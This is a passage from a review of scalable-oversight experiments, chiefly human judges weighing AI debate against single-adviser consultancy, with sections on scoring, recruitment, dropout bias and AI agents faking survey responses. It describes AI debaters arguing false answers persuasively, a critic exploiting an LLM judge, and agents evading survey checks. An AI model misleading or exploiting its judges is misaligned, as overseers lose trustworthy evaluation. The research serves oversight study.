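where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a judge is really 80% sure. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, reporting 80% gives an average score of −0.72. Reporting 99% gives −1.34, because each miss costs 6.6 points, and reporting 50% gives −1. A rule under which the true belief always earns the best average is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, so the reward for honesty was a place on a leaderboard.

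The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who gave 50–50 odds at the start and ended the session there would have scored −1, so consultancy judges did worse than that on average, even though they were right three times out of four. Extra rounds lowered their scores by up to 0.2 points, and confident mistakes cancelled out the gains from their accuracy. Their final confidence differed from their accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 11 in debates. Even in debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

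### What changed between the studies

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Debaters' quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Between rounds |
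| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same 19 people who debated |
| Comparison | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% (about half the questions) | 72.2% | 84% |
| Accuracy in the comparison | 73.3% (same questions) | 74.8% | 74% |

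The two studies compared debate with different baselines. The 2022 study tested whether arguments help judges who already have good quotations and a quick look at the story, while the 2023 study, by Michael and colleagues, tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one. Finding no benefit in the first is therefore compatible with finding one in the second. The 2023 study had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so much of the benefit of debate may have come from having two opposed readers select the evidence rather than from their arguments.

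In the two-turn study, the same judges answered before and after reading the counter-arguments, which makes the effect of a single reply easier to isolate. The reply did not help these judges, who could search the story but could not ask questions. Haste doesn't seem to explain the null results either. In a pilot for the single-turn study, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made little difference, and the two-turn judges had five minutes and had passed a selection test.

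The effect of debater skill is harder to assess. Michael and colleagues also ran debates with GPT-4 in place of the students, and judges' accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% when students debated. The difference was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill.

None of the studies isolated the effect of access to the story, the judge's questions, the open-ended length or the judges' practice. Michael and colleagues suspect that the hidden story, the questions and the unlimited rounds all helped, which seems likely, but the data can't be used to tell how much each contributed. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could begin to separate their effects. For example, it could hide the story from half the judges and let only some of the judges in each half ask questions.

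Hiding the story from the judge probably mattered a lot, because a judge who can look things up has less need of debaters. Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't look things up, but the reliance on a hidden story also limits how far the positive result extends. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael acknowledged that the result came from a single domain and that later tests with AI judges found no benefit on tasks without a hidden text.

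### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that consultancy is too weak a baseline for debate. The judge always sees both sides in a debate but sees only the wrong side in half of all consultancies, so debate would be expected to win.

The debate researchers chose an even split because a judge whose adviser is right 90% of the time can score 90% by believing everything, without supervising anything. Starting both protocols at 50–50 removes this shortcut and makes it easier to see how much the judge learned from the exchange. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in *Confirmation Bias* that an even split gives researchers as many cases with a wrong adviser as with a right one, so they can study both equally well.

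The simplest alternative is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used it alongside consultancy in a study with AI judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, added judges who could read the text, as an upper limit. Direct answering is a useful lower limit, but a judge who can't see the text is essentially guessing, so almost any information will improve on it.

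A tougher comparison is double consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser for each answer but neither adviser responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used it with AI models. Because the judge still hears both sides, any remaining advantage of a longer debate must come from the exchange between them. Using double consultancy with human debaters would have dealt with the most obvious objection to the 2023 result.

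Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, the adviser will learn to pick them even if it has no preference for the truth. Roger argued that this could beat debate, for example when the honest argument is only slightly more convincing on average and judges' reactions vary a lot. A debate then depends on one noisy comparison, so the honest side wins only slightly more than half the time, while an adviser trained on many cases learns to choose the honest side every time.

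One of the debate researchers replied that debaters could also be trained to choose their answers, and that open consultancy should be compared with this "open" debate. Another doubted that true arguments are more convincing when a judge hears them alone. A layperson might accept a proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, a proof that it is irrational, and would have to reject one only when seeing them together. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a way to check whether debate is working, but still wanted a comparison with the strongest alternative when deciding how best to use an untrusted expert.

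When an adviser is usually right, judges can score well by believing everything it says, so researchers have to check whether judges do better than that. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 participants, a language model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Ordinary consultancy cannot reveal this problem because the adviser is wrong half the time, so always believing it yields only 50% accuracy.

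Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would rather stop using judge accuracy as the main measure. They ask how much better an adviser does by telling the truth, and call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the adviser argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the adviser argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A protocol with a high score rewards honesty, whatever mix of honest and dishonest advisers the experimenters choose.

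They tried a version of this measure on 100 school mathematics problems with AI advisers and an AI judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge with no help and at most 0.37 for consultancy. They attribute consultancy's low score to the judge's questions, which gave the consultant more chances to mislead. But they also told the consultants, and not the debaters, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, so the instructions may explain part of the drop.

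The same idea applies roughly to the NYU data if the share of sessions an adviser won replaces the judge's probabilities. Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, honest ones must have won about 88%, or 2.2 times as often. In human debates, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, or more than five times as often. With human debaters, then, the case for debate looks stronger by this measure than by accuracy. With GPT-4, the measure favors consultancy instead. Honest advisers won 5.7 times as often as dishonest ones in consultancies and 3.5 times as often in debates, because GPT-4 was a poor liar when it had to persuade a judge alone.

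## Controlled experiments with AI debaters and advisers

Once language models could argue at length, researchers could test human judges on arguments that AI systems had written. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues asked non-experts to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions called for specialist knowledge, and others were about QuALITY stories that participants had only five minutes to look through. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts who supply the correct answers. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had questioned the model skilfully, for example by asking for specific facts and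 cross-examining it.

Two years later, Khan and colleagues had models debate QuALITY stories that the judges could not see. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated several versions of each speech and kept the one GPT-4 rated most convincing. People spent more than 1,000 hours judging the results. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question, and did better with debate than with consultancy. These judges, like those at NYU, had no reason to have prior opinions about a fictional story. Michael and colleagues had acknowledged that their own study did not test debate on people with strong views, who may show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and trust whatever supports an existing belief.

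### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted a subject on which people disagree but researchers know the answers, so they chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Their 68 judges were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 sceptics. In a debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate ran for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The models had reference sources and cited them. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

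Before and after each exchange, judges marked the claim true or false and stated their confidence. They were right about 63.2% of claims before debates and 70.1% after, compared with 61.4% before consultancies and 60.0% after. Most of the gap in final accuracy therefore arose during the exchange. Without the initial answers, the gap could also be explained by easier claims or better judges in the debate sessions.

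Debate raised accuracy by seven percentage points in both groups. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by less than five among sceptics, where the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the mainstream judges' losses came in sessions where their first answer was right and the adviser argued for the wrong side. They kept the right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions, while sceptics in the same position kept it in 60.9%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authority also trust an adviser that cites journal articles, but the experiment did not test this.

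Sceptics were nearly as accurate on particular claims as mainstream judges, with 62.0% of their answers right at the start of the debate sessions, compared with 64.2%. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who firmly believes in masks could easily get wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people with different outlooks than about people who hold a specific false belief. The most relevant sessions for studying false beliefs are those in which judges started out wrong and at least 70% confident. Judges corrected themselves in 33% of such debates and 42% of such consultancies, a difference that chance could easily explain.

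Judges' confidence was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231, while consultancy judges scored 0.335, worse than if they had always answered 50%.

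Each judge took part in several sessions, with an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies. These averages imply that about 51 people judged debates and all 68 judged consultancies, so the comparison of debate with consultancy is partly between different people. Judges could also apply what they learned in one session to later ones.

### An adviser that is usually right

Outside experiments, people usually consult one model and must decide whether to accept its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares them to judges in a consultancy. In practice, though, the model is right more than half the time, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues studied judges in this position.

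Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing the conversations that Bowman and colleagues had collected. On the specialist questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If skilful questioning had produced the good results, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Two partners with different knowledge can outperform either one alone in this way without detecting any mistakes, but the benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

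The message counts are not conclusive, because people may also talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, so they had no knowledge of their own to combine with the model's.

In Recchia and colleagues' own first experiment, 192 participants did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. The researchers chose topics that few participants would know: medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. Working alone, they were right 55% of the time. The researchers picked each person's four questions so that the model had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly beforehand. This gave every participant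 one question on which trusting the model would probably lead to a mistake.

On the questions the model had got wrong, participants who first read its arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who only chatted with it. In general, they also moved less towards its answer. The researchers had not planned that accuracy comparison, so it needs repeating.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants either noticed contradictions in the model's replies or combined several replies to work out the answer. Looking for contradictions would be of little use against a model that argued consistently for a wrong answer.

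### Twenty minutes of research

Those participants could check the model's claims only by asking it more questions. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about twenty minutes on online research per question and recording their screens. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question. These answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that most were right. Half the participants also received a list, generated by GPT-4, of points to check, such as the exact meaning of the word "klaku" in a Lojban translation.

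Participants gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. The second estimate shows how much of their eventual agreement with the model came from reading its answer and how much came from trying to check it.

The list did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people found support for one claim in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion.

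That is plausible, but misleading sources could have the same effect, because a quick web search may mislead people on the same questions that mislead a language model. To separate the two explanations, some participants would have to do the same research without seeing the model's answer. In a small addition to the main experiment, ten people worked without any AI help. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual results ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Accuracy among those 106 stayed much closer to the model's own 75%, as one would expect if most of them usually accepted its answers.

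The list of suggestions was also a weak aid. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% compared with 74%). For the remaining 39, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer and rewrote the instructions, and the gap disappeared. Because both changes came at once and the second group was small, it is unclear why.

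In the published version, Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple protocols they tried and note that they did not test multi-turn debates. Recchia also co-authored a study of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate or consultancy so that judges could not learn between sessions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for both the true and the false statements.

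A participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After stating their confidence, the participant read a debate with three short speeches per side, or questioned a single adviser for three rounds, and then chose again. In each condition, the researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, to see whether the arguments also led people to abandon correct answers.

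Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned an adviser (consultancy). Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73) than with debate (from 58 to 68), even though consultancy did not improve accuracy.

The debate group started ten points lower, and people who start below 50% can improve merely by guessing again. Carro and colleagues recorded everyone's first answer, so this can be checked. If the judges had only been guessing again, those who began wrong and those who began right would have switched at about the same rate. In debate, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), but only four of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up (11%). In consultancy, the two rates were close, at 41% for those who began wrong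 and 44% for those who began right. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the debates helped people tell true statements from false ones.

Debate helped people with a false general belief the most. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Another 89 participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could infer that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight and not a test flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The figure is almost the same as for the statements people had seen debated, but the data are compatible with a true difference of more than ten points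 in either direction. Carro and colleagues still take this similarity as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related statements.

### Discussion and voting

In the last two of the five conditions, participants read a debate, gave an answer, discussed the debate, and then answered again. Some held the discussion in a chat with other participants, in groups of two to four, for three to ten minutes. A researcher opened the session and posted neutral prompts to get everyone to take part. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after participants read the debate, then stayed almost the same after the discussion, at 62.2%. If the researchers had not asked for an answer before the discussion, they could easily have credited the discussion with a ten-point gain that came before it.

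The other participants each discussed the question with two language models, one arguing for each statement, and did not know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was statistically significant. After both kinds of discussion, people were considerably more confident than before the debate.

Carro and colleagues got their best results from voting, without collecting new data. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With either method, group accuracy rose by about 19 points after the debate, compared with 13 points for the individual members.

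Since the members of these groups never met, one confident person could not persuade the other two. But the votes came from the same people whose answers produced the debate and discussion results, so the voting results do not independently confirm that debate works. They also depend partly on how the researchers happened to sort people into groups. To test voting properly, researchers would recruit new participants and fix the groups before seeing any answers.

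### Why two sides helped

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recorded answers before and after the exchange, so readers can calculate from the published figures what happened to answers that were initially right or wrong.

| | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
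| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, judges corrected at least as large a share of their mistakes with one adviser as with two debaters. Debate did better because judges abandoned far fewer right answers. This is likely because nobody defends the right answer when the only adviser is wrong, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, judges who were initially right abandoned their answer in 71 of 140 sessions when the adviser argued against it, and in only 14 of 135 when the adviser agreed with them.

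If this is the main advantage of debate, its size should depend on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' judges ended up right in 84% of consultancies where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those where it did not. If an adviser is right in a share q of cases, and judges react in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q at 0.5, as in the experiment, this gives 60% for consultancy. At a q of about 0.7, consultancy matches the 70% that judges achieved with debate, and at 0.75 it is slightly ahead, at 72%. The crossing point is only approximate, because judges would probably trust a more reliable adviser more, but the calculation fits what Recchia and colleagues found. With a model that was right three times out of four, arguments for both sides brought no overall benefit but seemed to help on the questions the model had got wrong.

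Those are the questions that matter most for oversight. But a protocol that catches some mistakes by making judges doubt many correct answers isn't clearly better than accepting everything the model says. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using an oversight protocol had done better than people who were just given a modern model's preferred answer. The two studies in the table aren't such tests, because their advisers were wrong about half the time.

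The studies differ on who benefits most from debate. Sceptics and mainstream believers gained equally in Rahman and colleagues' study, but in Carro and colleagues' study people with a false general belief gained 24 points and the rest gained nine. Prior knowledge probably explains much of this, because Rahman and colleagues' sceptics already knew nearly as much about the specific claims as the mainstream judges, so they had no more to correct. The topics also differed, and while most people had lived through the pandemic and had time to form opinions about it, few can have had firm views on mirror molecules. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly for this reason, so their results may not hold for beliefs people care about.

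Accuracy after debate also varied widely, from 88% in Khan and colleagues' study to 70% for the COVID-19 claims and 58% in Carro and colleagues' single-judge condition. Khan and colleagues' debaters could use verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues' participants had no way to verify the debaters' claims and were told not to look anything up. Verified evidence may explain part of the gap, but the questions, models and judges also differed.

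### Longer and more technical work

Most of the questions in these experiments could be settled by a single fact that the judge lacks. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde could decide without reading further. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the subjects are unfamiliar, and that they involve no long chains of reasoning.

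In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave a different example of work that needs oversight, a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Such a report may contain hundreds of claims, and it can have a single important error or leave out something important even if every sentence is true. A judge would first have to find the problem, whereas in these experiments the judge already knew from the question where to look. A choice between two answers also doesn't show the judge's reasons, since someone who picks the right one may have spotted the flaw in the other argument or may have guessed.

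A group at NYU tried to move to technical material by asking people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Language models either debated the question or argued for one of the answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the group dropped the project after two pilots. One of the main reasons was that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading models at the time, would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. If a model lies badly, judges' success against it is no evidence that the protocol works, and the same is true of human debaters.

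Carro and colleagues used a newer model but had a similar worry, that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned general belief. This kept the two positions distinct but also prevented the dishonest debater from choosing whichever lie was easiest to defend, which made the experiment a weak test of judge hacking.

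Speech length is a further difficulty. Carro and colleagues limited speeches to 100 words to hold their participants' attention, which is enough for a date and a reason but not for the details of a proof or a clinical trial. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) faced a similar trade-off in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained models with an LLM judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting the judge but left it less room to explain subtle errors. They caution that debate may work differently for value judgements, questions with no clear right answer, and work that people find hard to evaluate.

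To study oversight of longer work, researchers would need documents in which experts had marked the errors. They could then count how many of these errors judges found with each protocol, and how many sound passages they rejected. Such studies would be expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per answer in their main experiment, for about twenty minutes of research on a question with two possible answers.

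## Recruiting, screening and protecting participants

When each answer costs $17.50, it matters who gives it. Researchers must decide whom their judges should represent, where to find them, how to select, train and pay them, when to exclude someone's data, and what they owe participants afterwards. These decisions affect one another. For example, a longer debate needs more patient judges, who cost more, and if only the patient ones finish, the results no longer represent everyone the researchers recruited.

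### Whom the judges should represent

The people who supervise AI systems include contractors paid to rate answers for weeks, experts such as surgeons asked to check medical advice, and ordinary users deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Contractors get practice and feedback, and they can lose the work if they are careless. None of this applies to a participant in a single online study, who may therefore judge quite differently from a contractor.

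Samples have also been geographically narrow. Rahman and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers living in the United States, and Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers in the United Kingdom. Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly criticizes experiments on AI persuasion for using mostly American and British participants. Narrow samples probably matter less for comparing two protocols than for estimating how accurate supervisors will be. But they could also affect a comparison if people working in a second language struggle more with a long debate than with a short answer.

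### Where to find them

Participants usually come from an online panel, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. Recchia and colleagues recruited for their first experiment through Prolific, a leading panel, and accepted only people who had had at least 97% of their earlier submissions approved by researchers. Participants received £18.16 for about an hour, or about £4.50 for each of the four questions they answered. They typically spent 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 on the questions and 18 on reasoning tests, so judging took up less than half the paid time. Panels can quickly supply thousands of people who have never seen the task, which suits experiments where each judge takes part only once.

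Recchia and colleagues suspected that commitment varied among these participants, so for their main experiment they turned to Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Applicants first completed a miniature version of the task, and the researchers hired those who had been punctual, committed and cooperative. Each then earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions over several weeks. Three of the first 70 dropped out. Long contracts provide more answers per trained participant and resemble paid data labelling more closely than a one-off study. They also give participants time to pass the work to someone else. The rules allowed this, and at least one freelancer did it, so an analysis that treats all 48 of that freelancer's answers as one person's would be mistaken.

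Students are cheap to hire and easy to supervise in person. Those on a debating team, who made up most of the participants in the study by Michael and colleagues, are also used to weighing arguments. But in a small group, each student has to judge repeatedly, and members come and go with the academic year.

Domain experts are the most realistic judges of specialist work, but they are scarce. Recchia and colleagues had them write and check questions instead of judging. To use experts as judges, researchers would need questions that are too hard for them but still have a known answer.

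Competitive debaters are better suited to arguing than to judging. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the largest group of them for AI research, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

| Source | Typical pay | Skill | Turnover | Closest real role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | £10 to £20 an hour | Mixed, little training | Often one session | User checking a chatbot |
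| Long-term freelancers | $17.50 per 20-minute question | Passed a trial task | 3 of the first 70 left | Paid data labeller |
| Students | Hourly wage | Good readers, can practise | Follows the academic year | Trained rater |
| Domain experts | Usually the highest | Specialist knowledge | Hard to replace | Specialist reviewer |
| Competitive debaters | £30 an hour plus bonuses | Skilled at arguing | 43 of 56 returned for a second study | Stand-in for an AI debater |

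### Champions, canvassers and a tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people in four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people held text conversations. Most talked with an AI system or a person who tried to change their view of a policy or, in the last experiment, to get them to donate to charity. For a fair comparison, the researchers needed human persuaders who were skilled and tried hard, just as debate experiments need people who can lie well.

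To find skilled persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the first experiment, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. For the third experiment, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

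The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and practised on about five real participants. In each skilled group, the four best persuaders won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, which gave those unlikely to finish in the top four a reason to try harder. The bonus was £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, or about £8 to £10.

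Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, unselected workers moved opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. Canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions more than any of these groups did, and by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

These figures suggest that a tournament among ordinary workers may be nearly as good as hiring champions for a team that needs people to play AI debaters. The uncertainty ranges of the three skilled groups overlap, and the tournament winners cost £24 an hour, compared with £140 for the canvassers. But the winners also had more practice, higher pay and larger bonuses than the unselected workers, so selection may explain only part of their lead. Finding the winners also took thousands of paid conversations.

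Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They became only one point more persuasive, which could be chance. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Human stand-ins may therefore represent AI debaters reasonably well under tight word limits and badly without them, although the persuaders in this study had no opponent.

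### When screening creates the result

Screening participants before random assignment changes which people the result describes, but removing participants afterwards can create a difference between conditions that has nothing to do with the protocols.

Rahman and colleagues needed judges with particular beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and kept 68. Screening alone cost nearly $2,000, or $29 per judge. They counted people as sceptics if they thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They also selected for clear, consistent and thorough answers. Sceptics who fill in a long survey carefully may be more open to evidence than others, so the benefit these sceptics got from debate may not extend to the rest.

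The choice of debate judges is a more serious problem. After the consultancies, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better and more practised. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But thoughtful people may learn more from any exchange. Comparing these 51 people's debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

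Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded those who finished very quickly or failed an attention check. The check came after the debate or consultancy, so if one protocol is duller or harder to follow, more of its participants will fail, and those who remain will be unusually attentive. When participants with true general beliefs outnumbered those with false ones, or vice versa, the researchers also removed some of the larger group at random, which wastes paid work but does not favour careful readers.

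Pay also differed between conditions, averaging £16.93 an hour for people who read a debate and answered about the same statement, and £11.48 for those in the consultancy condition. The higher pay may have led debate readers to try harder. Part of the gap may exist only because they finished sooner than expected, which raises the hourly rate when the fee is fixed.

Participants who quit can distort a comparison in the same way as participants whom researchers exclude. Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and researchers assign 100 people to each. Half of each group judge carefully and are right 80% of the time, while the other half hurry and guess, so they are right 50% of the time. Both protocols should give 65% accuracy. But debates take longer to read, and 30 of the hurried people in the debate group quit. The expected accuracy of those who remain is about 71%, which makes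 debate look better than consultancy.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judges who finish | 50 (40 right) | 50 (40 right) |
| Hurried judges who finish | 50 (25 right) | 20 (10 right) |
| Measured accuracy | 65 of 100 = 65% | 50 of 70 = 71% |

Debate now looks six points better, although it helped nobody.

A method called Lee bounds shows how much unequal dropout could have biased the result. The researcher removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share, first to favour one conclusion as much as possible and then to favour the opposite. Here that means removing 30 of the 100 consultancy judges. Consultancy accuracy would be 65 out of 70, or 93%, if all 30 had answered wrongly, and 35 out of 70, or 50%, if all 30 had answered correctly. Debate could therefore be anywhere from 21 points worse to 21 points better, so the experiment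 doesn't show which is more accurate. The method assumes that anyone who stayed in the condition with more dropout would also have stayed in the other.

In the persuasion experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after the software had matched them with a partner. In two of the four experiments, fewer people left the AI and control conditions than the human conditions. So few participants left that the AI remained more persuasive even under the least favourable assumption about the missing participants.

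Researchers can avoid much of this by putting attention and comprehension checks before random assignment. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their exclusion rules, which kept them from choosing rules to favor a particular result. But one rule removed people who averaged less than two minutes per question, and participants with two extra arguments to read were probably less likely to be removed. Asking judges for a provisional verdict after every round would also help, because researchers would then have an answer from those who quit.

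### Judges who ask a chatbot

If judges paste a debate into a chatbot and report its verdict, the experiment tests LLM judges instead of human ones. How often participants use AI like this depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses from Prolific and over 80% from Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases.

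Other researchers have looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five tests that almost all the people passed and many agents failed. Some measured typing patterns, and others hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

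*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports lower figures. Among its 5,200 respondents, agents were detected in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% of those from other providers. Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built its main detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot test the tool. The two sets of figures may still be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who paste text or look up answers.

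The Prolific-funded study concluded that careless or dishonest people were a bigger problem than agents. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces that pass on participants from elsewhere, and cost less per usable response. That conclusion favors Prolific, but Zhang and colleagues independently found the fewest suspicious responses on its platform too.

Participants who get help from a chatbot are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit, since people also copy text for innocent reasons. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds of respondents said they had never used a language model to answer open questions.

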